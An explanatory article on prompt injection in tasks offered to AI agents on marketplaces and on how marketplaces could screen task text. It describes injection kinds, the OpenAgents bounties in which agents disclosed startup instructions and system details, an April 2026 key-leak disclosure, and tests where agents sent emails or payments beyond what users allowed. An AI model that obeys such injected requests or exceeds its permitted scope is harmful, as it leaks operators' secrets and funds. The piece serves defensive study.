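# Prompt injection in tasks offered to AI agents, and how marketplaces can screen for it

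## AI agents, their operators and task marketplaces

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a browser, a code runner or a payment service. A task marketplace is a platform where third parties post work that agents can find, accept and earn money from. The posters may be people, companies or other agents. To do the work, an agent has to read what a stranger wrote and act on it, so a poster can include instructions that make the agent act against the interests of whoever runs it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A marketplace can try to catch it by screening the text of each task before agents receive it, then passing, flagging, cleaning or blocking the text.

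### How an agent works

Until recently, people meant very different things by "agent". In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison recalls collecting 211 definitions on Twitter, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. He now defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a similar working description but adds that the system acts on behalf of a user.

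A language model only produces text, so an AI agent also needs ordinary software around the model, which developers call the harness. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, a goal and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, such as to open a certain web page, and the harness opens the page and adds its contents to the conversation. The model then processes the updated conversation and outputs another request, and this loop repeats until it reaches the goal. Earlier steps stay in the conversation and serve as short-term memory.

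The model receives the operator's instructions and the contents of a stranger's web page as one long text. The harness can label the parts, but the model's next action still depends on the whole text.

### The operator, the agent, the poster and the marketplace

On a task marketplace, an operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and gives it its standing instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word slightly more narrowly, for those who build products on its programming interface, as distinct from Anthropic itself and from end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* uses "developers" for the corresponding role. Both companies distinguish the builder of a product from its user, but this distinction often matters little on a marketplace, since someone who runs a single agent on a laptop is both.

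The operator knows those instructions and decides which files, accounts and funds the agent can reach. That choice largely determines how much damage an injection can do. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same injection may achieve little against an agent in a tight sandbox (a closed-off environment with few permissions) but may leak data from an agent with broad access to files and stored passwords.

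Operators often do not know what a task says. Many install a skill, a downloadable bundle of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a kind of job. ClawHub's *Opentask Worker*, a review on a public registry of skills, describes one that goes through a list of open tasks and bids on all that meet its criteria, without confirmation of each bid. Another review, ClawHub's *Agent to Agent Task Platform* (2026), covers a skill that suggests a routine every four to eight hours in which the agent hires others, accepts or rejects their work and posts reviews. ClawHub found no spending limits or required approvals in it. The current plugin from OpenTask, the marketplace both skills serve, requires an explicit confirmation value for riskier actions. This helps if the operator's software asks a person before supplying the value.

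The agent sees both the standing instructions and the task, and it is usually the only party that does. It also has whatever access the operator gave it.

Posters control the task text and know what they really want from it. They do not see the operator's instructions, and when they post publicly, they cannot tell which agents will read the task.

The marketplace sees every task and the account that posted it, and it decides what to publish. It cannot see the operator's instructions or the agent's tools, and in many cases it cannot watch the agent work. For example, OpenTask's *Agent to Agent Task Platform*, an earlier version of the marketplace's documentation, lists running agents on the platform among its deliberately omitted features. The agents run on their operators' machines, and the marketplace sees only what they send back.

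### The life of a task

OpenTask is a marketplace where agents hire other agents. Its earlier documentation includes a harmless sample task in which the poster offers 500 USDC, a digital token that tracks the US dollar, to have someone write documentation for a programming interface.

The poster, or the poster's agent, first submits a title and a description of 10 to 20,000 characters. Skill tags, a budget, a deadline and a checklist of acceptance criteria are optional. The task text is all the material a poster supplies for a task, including requirements, comments and attachments.

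Screening belongs at this point, after the poster submits the task and before any agent can read it. At Agentalent, another marketplace, administrators review job postings before publication and may reject or modify them, according to its *Terms of Service*. OpenTask's documentation for agents describes no screening of task text. The documentation job should pass screening easily.

In the next step, discovery, a worker agent requests the newest tasks from OpenTask, or searches titles and descriptions by keyword, and opens the ones that fit its skills. Because the agent reads the task text before accepting a job, an injection can act on it while it is still browsing, and a check that runs only at acceptance would come too late.

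If the job looks suitable, the agent bids. The sample bid in the documentation is for 450 USDC and two days, with room for a plan, assumptions, questions and a way to verify the result. Only the poster can see the bids. The poster can respond to a bid with a counter-offer or hire the bidder. Hiring creates a contract with a fixed copy of the agreed terms, rejects the other bids and closes the task.

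The agent does the work on its operator's side and submits a link to the result with notes on how to check it. The poster pays from an outside wallet. OpenTask prepares the payment request and verifies the transaction on the blockchain without holding the money. The poster can accept the work only after that verification. Both parties can then leave a review.

Text keeps arriving after a task is posted. Anyone with the right access can comment on an open public task, the poster can edit the task, and the two parties exchange private messages during bidding and after hiring. A marketplace that screens only the original posting leaves these comments, edits and messages unchecked.

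### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that someone places in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The idea became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could abandon a translation task and follow a command in the text it was supposed to translate. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Willison has since credited the term to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had used it on 13 May 2022.

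The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack on programs that paste whatever a visitor types into a database command. If the visitor types part of a command, the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how models then worked. One OpenAI model in 2022 already took instructions and input in separate fields, but injections in the input field still worked.

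AI companies have relied on training instead. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, says that developer messages take precedence over user messages and advises never putting untrusted text in a developer message. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* adds that the company trains its models to tell trusted from untrusted instructions and to ignore attacks. A model trained this way tends to rank instructions correctly, but it lacks the guarantee that a database gets from separate channels.

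An injection is direct when the user types it into the system, and indirect when it sits in a web page, document or tool result that the system retrieves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and was the first to study it. The paper showed that an outsider could reach other people's sessions by planting text where a model was likely to find it, whereas most people had until then pictured a user attacking a chatbot in their own session. It demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat, code-completion tools and test applications built with GPT-4. It also distinguished passive delivery, where the text waits in a public place until a model retrieves it, from active delivery, such as an email to the victim's assistant. A public task is passive delivery by this definition. OpenTask also lets a poster send a proposal to one chosen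 agent, which is much closer to active delivery.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which is an attempt to get past the safety rules built into the model, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. In *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, Willison (2025) calls an attack prompt injection only when trusted text from an application's developer has been joined with untrusted text from someone else. The two overlap, since an injection can carry a jailbreak, and jailbreaking techniques can defeat defences against injection.

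The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters to anyone choosing a detector. Willison warns that a product trained on jailbreaks may stop an odd story designed to extract a dangerous recipe but let through a plain request to forward some sales figures to an outsider. That request contains nothing offensive or dangerous in itself and is harmful only because of who is asking. Some marketplace tasks are malicious without containing an injection. For example, a task might openly ask for stolen passwords, which the marketplace may well forbid.

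An injection can happen by accident. In June 2024 Willison described a chatbot that someone had connected to his software's documentation. When asked about the meaning of life, it answered as a gerbil. The search had retrieved release notes containing a sample prompt for a gerbil character, and the model had followed it. The notes were legitimate documentation of the kind the OpenTask sample job calls for, and a task that included them would be hard to classify by wording alone.

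### Why task text is a special case

An agent should treat a web page only as information. If an operator asks for a summary of a page that contains an instruction to send an email, the agent can ignore that instruction, and any others on the page, and still have everything it needs for the summary. Task text is different because the agent should follow it, within limits.

This makes some of the standard advice hard to apply. OpenAI tells developers never to let untrusted data directly drive what an agent does, and to extract only specific structured fields from outside material. A marketplace agent can handle a budget or a deadline that way, but not the task description, which is there to tell the agent what to do. OpenAI also explains injections to the public as attempts to make an AI do something "you did not ask for". That explanation fits less well when an operator has sent an agent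 to a marketplace to do what strangers ask, within limits.

A screen therefore needs to find only override instructions, which are injected instructions that conflict with what the operator has told the agent or allowed it to do. In the documentation job, a request to read the code and follow a house style is ordinary work. A request for the password to the agent's own marketplace account is an override under almost any operator's rules. A request to install an extra software package could be either, because some operators allow it and others do not, and the marketplace cannot see which rule applies.

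Security reviews of marketplace skills face the same difficulty. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *openclaw-task-worker* (2026), an audit of a skill for finding and doing tasks, lists prompt injection among its findings because the skill fetches untrusted text from a remote server and has the agent carry out the tasks in it. It still rates the skill "safe" overall. Snyk's *taskmarket* (2026), an audit of a skill for another marketplace, gives a medium-risk warning, partly because the agent must run commands from the marketplace's public interface exactly as they arrive. Neither audit reports an actual attack. Gen's finding would apply to nearly any skill of this type, since these skills are designed to fetch strangers' instructions and carry them out.

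ClawHub sensibly advises operators to treat task descriptions and messages from other agents as untrusted external content, but an agent must still follow some of the instructions in a description to complete a job.

### Counting a screen's mistakes

Some screens match text against fixed patterns. Others use a classifier, a model trained to score how likely a text is to contain an injection. Still others use a language-model screener, a general language model prompted to check whether a text contains one. Whatever the method, each decision to flag or pass a text has one of four outcomes.

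| | The screen flags it | The screen passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious text** | Caught attack (true positive) | Missed attack (false negative) |
| **Harmless text** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, sensitivity or recall, is the share of malicious texts that the screen flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. One common source of false positives is over-defence, where a screen flags harmless text because it contains words that are common in attacks. For example, a screen could easily flag a job that involves documenting sample prompts.

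Precision is the share of flagged texts that are malicious. Low precision most directly affects moderators who review flagged tasks by hand, because they spend most of their day on tasks from honest posters. Precision also depends on how common attacks are, so a screen with high precision on a test set where half the texts are attacks can produce mostly false alarms on a marketplace where nearly every task is honest.

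## How instructions in a task override the operator, and reported cases

An injected instruction overrides the operator when it has more influence on the model's next action than the operator's instructions do. Recent models usually resist this. In published tests, attack success rates ranged from zero to more than 75%, depending on the model, the kind of work and the number of attempts. There is less evidence from real use. The case closest to a task marketplace is a set of bounties on GitHub in 2026, where several agents published their own startup instructions because the tasks included instructions to do so.

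### One sequence of tokens

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The operator's standing instructions, the list of tools, the earlier steps and the task text all go through this, and they end up in one long sequence. From that sequence the model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next:

P(next token | all earlier tokens)

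The software running the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. It produces every reply and tool request this way.

The formula has no separate term for the operator. Suppose that in OpenTask's sample documentation job, the operator tells the agent to keep passwords private, but the task description includes a request for a password along with the finished pages. Both instructions are in the sequence and affect the probabilities, so whether the reply includes the password depends on which has the stronger effect. Nothing outside the model compares the two instructions first, unless the operator has added a separate check.

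The harness inserts special tokens called role markers into the sequence to show where each part of the conversation begins and whether it comes from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. Good software stops a poster from forging a marker by turning any lookalike in the task text into ordinary characters. But even a real marker is only another token, and it affects the model because the training examples consistently gave more weight to text after some markers than after others.

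A model's ranking of instructions is a learned tendency with no enforcement behind it. It is usually strong, but unfamiliar wording or an unusual situation can defeat it. An operating system, by contrast, refuses any program that requests a file it has no right to open, however the request is worded. A harness can enforce some limits in the same way. For example, an agent with no payment tool cannot pay anyone, whatever the task says.

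The label on the task text also depends on the operator's software. An agent that fetches a task with a tool normally receives it labeled as tool output, which ranks low. Other software pastes the task into a user message, as OpenAI recommends for untrusted input. But on a marketplace, the operator may also send the agent its daily instructions in user messages, which gives the poster's text the same rank as those instructions.

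### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI researchers published the best-known training method, the instruction hierarchy, in April 2024. It ranked the developer's system message above the user's messages, and those above text from tools and web pages. The researchers generated examples in which lower-ranked text contained an instruction, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the instruction if it was compatible with higher-ranked ones and otherwise to answer as if it were absent. The trained model resisted many more attacks, including some types that the examples did not cover, but it also refused some harmless requests. That July, GPT-4o mini became the first OpenAI product to use the method.

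Marketplace work is hard to fit into this scheme. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, but someone who has authority can delegate some of it to them. An operator who sends an agent out to find paid work has delegated some authority to the people who post tasks, but may not have thought to specify its limits.

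Ranking instructions by their source only settles conflicts between them. If a poster asks for the startup instructions and the operator has written nothing about keeping them private, no written instructions conflict. The model has to infer what the operator would have wanted, which is harder than applying a ranking.

Newer training relies on automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses in other models, including weaknesses to prompt injection. GPT-Red was trained through self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model improve by competing with each other, and OpenAI uses the attacks it finds to make its models more robust. OpenAI says it built GPT-Red because its existing methods of looking for weaknesses did not scale, and because its latest models scored so high on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests could no longer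 show which model was better. A near-perfect score on an older test is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist new attacks.

None of this training guarantees protection. Google wrote in a 2025 paper on securing agents that relying on the model's judgement alone was insufficient because models remained susceptible to prompt injection. It also rejected relying only on fixed restrictions, which ignore context and can make an agent much less useful. OpenAI similarly warns developers that an agent can still make mistakes or be tricked even if they take every precaution it recommends.

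### The publicly known kinds of injection

The oldest kind of injection is an open command to disregard earlier instructions, as Riley Goodside demonstrated in 2022. Attackers still use it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler, found one in 2026 on a website impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Such a command openly conflicts with the operator's instructions, so it is the easiest kind to include in training and probably the easiest for a current model to resist.

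In another kind of injection, the attacker pretends to be the operator, the marketplace, a security team or the company that made the model. The attacker presents the text as a higher-ranked instruction rather than asking the agent to disregard one. The fake DeBank site also did this, with invented signs of trustworthiness and a claim to be the official address. A well-trained model should go by the role marker and treat anything that arrives in a tool result as a tool result, even if it is labelled as a message from the operator.

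According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), some coding agents automatically load certain files at the start of each session and treat the contents as authoritative. The report describes criminals who put jailbreaks in these files to remove the safety rules from agents they run themselves. If a marketplace task involves working in the poster's code repository, the agent may load a file that the poster wrote and treat it as if it came from the operator.

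Some injections use the formatting of a web page or document to hide text from human readers, while software that extracts the text still passes it to the model. A moderator who checks only the displayed version of a task could therefore approve something quite different from what agents receive. Hiding the text mainly serves to keep people from noticing it, and does not necessarily make a model more likely to obey it.

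The last kind is an improper request presented as an ordinary requirement of the task. Google's security engineers call this task injection. The text neither claims special authority nor tells the agent to disregard anything. Zscaler found an example on a site posing as a software library's documentation, which presented a $3 licence key as the fix for an error. Programmers sometimes have to buy a key to use a library, so an agent trying to finish a coding job could mistake the payment for a normal step.

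Task injection is particularly well suited to marketplaces because a task consists largely of requirements, and the agent has to judge each one by the action it requires.

These kinds often occur together. The fake DeBank site combined hidden text, an open command and a false claim of authority.

### The OpenAgents bounties

OpenAgents was a repository on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code and propose changes to it. Its maintainers listed issues, which describe bugs or missing features, and offered bounties for resolving many of them. The known bounties ranged from $2,200 to $9,000 for jobs such as repairing a login check or adding clearer error messages. By June 2026, the repository had attracted agents whose operators had set them to look for paid programming work.

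Most of the issues required the contributor to submit a note along with the repair. The note had to contain the full instructions that the agent had received before its first user message, and details of the computer it was running on. In one issue, the stated reason was that the project's automated checks needed the note. At least eleven issues included some version of the request. It was a task injection in Google's sense because it was listed among the technical requirements and looked like routine documentation.

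The repository also used hidden text. Its contributor guide carried a visible notice that the project was research, that the bounties were symbolic and paid no money, and that nobody would merge the submissions into working software. Before and after this notice, the maintainers had placed comments instructing automated readers to disregard it and carry on with the work. GitHub does not display these comments, but an agent reading the underlying text would see them.

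On 21 May someone posted an issue warning agents that they would not be paid. An automated script closed and locked the issue because the project accepted issues only from its own members and contributors.

Several agents did as the bounties asked. In June, one agent's submission included the opening of its startup instructions and named its operating system, home directory and working directory. Another agent, running Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding tool, listed software versions and the address of a local network proxy. A third described its role as a money-making "digital employee" that scanned several repositories for bounties, which sounds like its operator's wording. None of these agents needed the information to repair the code.

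At least one operator seems to have regretted it. The owner of one account asked the maintainers to completely delete two submissions because they contained sensitive data. The owner had already closed them and deleted the account's own copy of the code, but feared the text would remain visible in GitHub's records.

Later submissions disclosed less. One account that had earlier included startup instructions left them out of a new submission dated 25 June. That submission still included a contributor name, the tool and model, the date, a software version, the operating system and the type of processor. The operator may have noticed the leak and changed the agent's instructions. The same model can also respond differently to two requests, especially if their wording differs. Both explanations are simpler than the agent having learned from experience.

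The project's script rejected the submissions with a standard message that the repair was incomplete and invited contributors to try again within two hours. An agent that follows such messages could disclose more information each time it was rejected.

This account comes from a single blogger, who read the public submissions and quoted from them. It is good evidence that the submissions contained these texts, but weaker evidence of what the operators had told their agents, because a model asked for its instructions may shorten them or make some up, and only the operator can check. Some of the quoted text was also the standard opening of a well-known coding tool, which reveals little about whoever was using it.

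The case also cannot give a failure rate. The quoted submissions have numbers above 5,000, but GitHub numbers issues and submissions in one series, so these numbers do not show how many submissions there were. Nobody has published a count of the agents that read the request and did not comply. It is also unclear how many of the disclosures were overrides in the strict sense, because some operators may have allowed full disclosure, even if carelessly. The request for deletion is the best sign that at least one disclosure was unwanted.

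The maintainers' motives are unknown too. They called the project an academic study, but the blogger did not establish what they did with the information. The disclosures could still help an attacker, because posters normally cannot see an operator's instructions, and a poster who obtains them can tailor the next task to them. A request for startup instructions is therefore suspicious in almost any task, whoever posts it.

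### The GitHub disclosure of April 2026

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University disclosed a weakness in three agents that work on GitHub. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* names them as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. An outsider could put instructions into an issue, a comment or the title of a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The agent would then reveal access keys where the outsider could read them.

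These agents are in much the same position as a worker on a task marketplace. They read requests from strangers, are supposed to act on some of what those requests contain, and have access to secrets. Some also start automatically when an outsider opens an issue or a pull request, so the repository owner may not get to read the text first. Someone had to assign the issue to Copilot, but that person could not see the injected part.

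Anthropic rated the flaw in its product as critical, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10. Google paid the researchers $1,337. GitHub at first called the finding a known limitation of its architecture, then reopened the report and paid $500. In March it had published plans to restrict which credentials its automated workflows can use and to add a firewall for outgoing traffic. Those measures limit the damage after an injection has succeeded, but they do not make the model better at ranking instructions.

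According to Techzine, the researchers obtained the keys in their own demonstrations, so the disclosure shows that widely used agents were vulnerable but not that criminals had exploited them. The placement of outside text also matters. Anthropic's tool had inserted the pull request's title into the system prompt, the highest-ranked part of the conversation that a developer controls, so even a model that ranked its instructions perfectly would have given the outsider's words too much weight.

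### How often injections turn up in the wild

The available counts of prompt injection attacks come from companies that sell protection against them. The counts measure different things, and none is a count of marketplace tasks.

Check Point Research reported in July 2026 that its detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed. The company takes the rise as a sign that indirect prompt injection is becoming more important, because long payloads are more typical of attacks that arrive in documents and other outside content. *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, a Check Point page promoting the report, makes a stronger claim in its headline, "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months".

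The headline goes beyond the company's data, which show an increase in what its own products flagged. A long jailbreak that a user typed or pasted into a chatbot could also count as a longer malicious payload. The increase may well be real, but changes in the detector or in the mix of customers might account for part of it. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every 200 harmless prompts, those false alarms would make up about half of a 1% detection figure.

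Zscaler described two campaigns, the $3 licence scam and the fake DeBank site, and traced the licence scam to a GitHub account with ten repositories that linked to similar sites. This is direct evidence that people are building pages to manipulate agents, but it does not show how many agents visited them or how many paid. The licence scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suggests that the owner may have used the wallet in earlier attacks. *Fooling AI Agents*, published by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reports injections found on real websites.

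Zscaler built an agent and ran it with 26 models to see whether the sites would work. In the licence test, the agent had a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit. Four models made the payment: two from Meta's Llama 3 family, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In the DeBank test, two models rated the fake site as legitimate. GPT-5.4 did so when it had other web sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it had only the fake page. All 26 models recognised the fake when they could compare it with the official site.

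Zscaler overstates these results when it describes them as "measurable real-world impact". They come from the company's own sandboxed tests, according to Mascellino's (2026) news report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. No real money was at risk, and a sensible spending limit would reduce an operator's losses in a real attack. The tests show that the same page can fool one model but not another, and that having a reliable source for comparison helps.

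The precision of a marketplace's screen depends on the share of its tasks that contain an injection. That share cannot be estimated from Check Point's prompts or Zscaler's websites, so the marketplace would have to check a sample of its own tasks by hand.

### How often current models follow injections

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. For prompt injection, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the model follows the injected instructions. Some companies instead report a robustness score, the share of attacks that the model resists.

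Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the success of attacks depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on the model never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but often did when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic's later models did better on coding. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5, found that attackers who adapted their attempts to the model succeeded about a fifth as often as they did against Opus 4.8.

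OpenAI separates direct attacks, which come through the chat, from indirect ones, which arrive through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 rarely failed on direct attacks but failed more often on indirect ones. The security company NeuralTrust noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, scored better with connectors, which are ready-made links to outside services, than with function calls, which developers use to give an agent tools of their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, covers prompt injection again, and Cross (2026) gives the results for GPT-6 Sol in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

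The table converts OpenAI's robustness scores into success rates by subtracting them from 100%.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
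| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Connectors | About 0% | NeuralTrust |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Function calls | About 9% | NeuralTrust |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.01% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |

The rows should not be read as a ranking, because the companies chose their own attacks and settings, and a model can look safer because it faced weaker attacks. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is the most useful because both figures come from the same test. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. However, Anthropic judged the model's overall resistance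 to attacks on agents to be broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8.

Google and Meta publish fewer figures that fit in such a table, so an operator who picks one of their models has little official data to rely on. Google's card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute success rates, according to VentureBeat. A later VentureBeat comparison found that Meta, which releases models for others to run, reports figures for separate protective software but not for the models' own resistance.

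The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and, in November, Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But not all operators upgrade, and many choose cheaper models. A marketplace usually cannot tell which model will read a task, so the best results in the table do not apply to all the agents that read its tasks.

Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. In the test of Opus 4.6 through the graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and reaching a success rate of 79% took about 200 attempts. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, eight would have been enough, so some of the scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Repetition still raised the success rate more than fourfold, and a poster who can submit many tasks, or edit one repeatedly, can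 make many attempts.

A public task also reaches many agents at once. If 1,000 agents running GPT-6 Sol read a malicious task, it would succeed against about 29 of them on average, based on the model's rate for indirect injection. The true number could be far from that, because OpenAI's figure is an average over many attacks. A marketplace task contains one particular text, which might fail against every copy of a model or work on most of them.

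## What can be judged from task text alone

Whether a request in a task is improper often depends on the operator's instructions, which a marketplace can't see when it screens the task. Some requests are improper under almost any operator's instructions, and a marketplace can ban those. But bad tasks are rare, so even a screen that looks accurate in a test can flag more honest tasks than bad ones.

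### Why permission matters

Most defences treat an injection as an instruction hidden in material that should contain only information. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that this misses the harder cases, which depend on context. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions the department head's approval. Nothing in it looks like an attack, but the right response depends on whether the department head really approved the refund, which an agent cannot determine from the email. An agent that disregards all such statements is safe from the false ones, but it also ignores real approvals.

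Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow the framework of contextual integrity from the privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum. Under this framework, whether it is right to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. A doctor may describe a patient's illness to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five factors to an agent's actions, replacing the terms with the authority behind the action. In their experiments, that authority comes from the user of an email assistant, whose role matches that of the operator on a marketplace.

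A task's text usually shows what the poster wants and where the result should go, but not what the operator of the agent reading it has allowed. An operator who hires out an agent does not thereby allow it to do everything a poster asks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, treats any authority that a user delegates to an outside source as limited by the user's task and the policy in force.

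### The paired-email experiment

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model to write 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair had the same body except for one clause. In the "authority" version, the sender claimed that permission already existed, for example that company policy had cleared the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements. In the neutral version, the sender only mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. The researchers banned the stock phrases of prompt injection and required words such as "assistant" to appear in both versions, so that vocabulary alone would not distinguish them.

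They then gave the emails to an agent that had a tool for sending email. Under a restrictive prompt, the user asked the agent only to read, for example to summarise pending messages, while under a permissive prompt, the user authorised replies. The correct behaviour was never to send email under the restrictive prompt and nearly always to send it under the permissive one, whichever clause the received email contained.

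The test used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and SecAlign-70B, a version of it with extra training to resist prompt injection. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

| Model | Restrictive prompt, neutral email | Restrictive prompt, authority email | Permissive prompt, neutral email | Permissive prompt, authority email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
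| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Correct behaviour | 0% | 0% | About 100% | About 100% |

The false claim of authority made little difference, adding about four percentage points for Llama and three for SecAlign. The larger failure is that Llama sent an email about half the time when the user had asked only for a summary. The system prompt may partly explain this, since it told the agent to act without asking first whenever it judged an action appropriate. SecAlign did even worse. The researchers suggest that its training had targeted familiar injection patterns, or had assumed a simpler situation in which an agent should never act on outside text.

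The other half of the experiment is closer to what a marketplace does. The researchers gave the emails, without any user prompt, to Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers from Meta that score text for signs of an attack. They measured the results by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen authority email higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, with ties counting as half. A perfect classifier gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Prompt Guard got 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 got 0.59, so neither could usefully tell the two versions apart.

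The classifiers had to tell apart the two clauses, not the two kinds of permission, so this result doesn't quite measure the context problem. By the researchers' standard, replying to either version is wrong under the restrictive prompt and right under the permissive one. A classifier could therefore have scored a perfect 1 without helping to decide whether the agent should reply.

The difference between the clauses is in the text, and a careful person who knew what to look for could usually spot the claim of existing permission. The classifiers therefore did not fail for lack of context. More likely, Meta trained them to detect something else. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of three detectors, found that the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 responded mainly to harmful content. The model gave a harmlessly worded instruction inside a document a score of 0.005 out of 1, and a harmful one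 in the same position 0.072. The near-chance result is good evidence that these two products miss false claims of permission, but not that every text classifier would.

A screen that reads only the email must treat it the same way whatever the user has allowed. Better training cannot change this, and no experiment is needed to show it.

### What the missing context is worth

Other tests in the same paper suggest that context can help a good deal, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could read the user's restrictive prompt, wrongly sent a reply to only 0.67% of the original authority emails. GPT-5.4 did so for 8.0% and Gemini 3 Pro for 49.7%. Even with this context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a reply in 145 of 150 scenarios when an attacking model repeatedly rewrote the emails with invented background. That attacker had the agent's system prompt and feedback on every attempt, which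 someone posting a task on a marketplace would not normally have.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also wrote 300 scenarios in which a user delegated one kind of work and the agent later received a request outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the out-of-scope request 29.9% of the time, but 7.0% of the time when it had first seen a few legitimate requests. The rate fell less for GPT-5.4 (36.2% to 24.5%) and Gemini 3 Pro (32.2% to 24.2%).

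An explicit rule helped more. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked for both an authorised internal job and an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of them, but never did so when the user had stated that external communication needed approval. The same rule reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%. An operator can write such a rule in a sentence, but a marketplace cannot tell which operators have done so.

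*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) measures what a detector loses when it can't see the user's request. The paper's detector removes suspicious sentences from a document before an agent reads it, judging each sentence against the rest of the document and the request. A version without the request performed similarly on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks. On AgentDyn, which has longer and more complicated tasks, removing the request lowered the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present from 36.7% to 28.3%, and raised the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 3.5% to 7.9%.

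Those differences are modest, and the published scores imply only about 60 tasks, so the drop in completed work amounts to roughly five tasks. Removing the surrounding document had a larger effect, cutting the share of tasks completed to 16.7%. This is fairly encouraging for marketplaces, which lack the operator's request but have the whole task. They should judge a suspicious sentence together with the rest of the posting.

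### Does "always" hold?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. An appendix turns part of the argument into a theorem. Imagine two situations in which an agent receives exactly the same information. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has produced the information and the action is not appropriate. Let p be the probability that the agent acts. Because the agent cannot tell the situations apart, p is the same in both. Its chance of wrongly acting in the attack is p, and its chance of wrongly refusing the legitimate request is 1 − p, so the two always add up to one:

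p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. An agent that always responds the same way to the same information is certain to be wrong in one of the situations.

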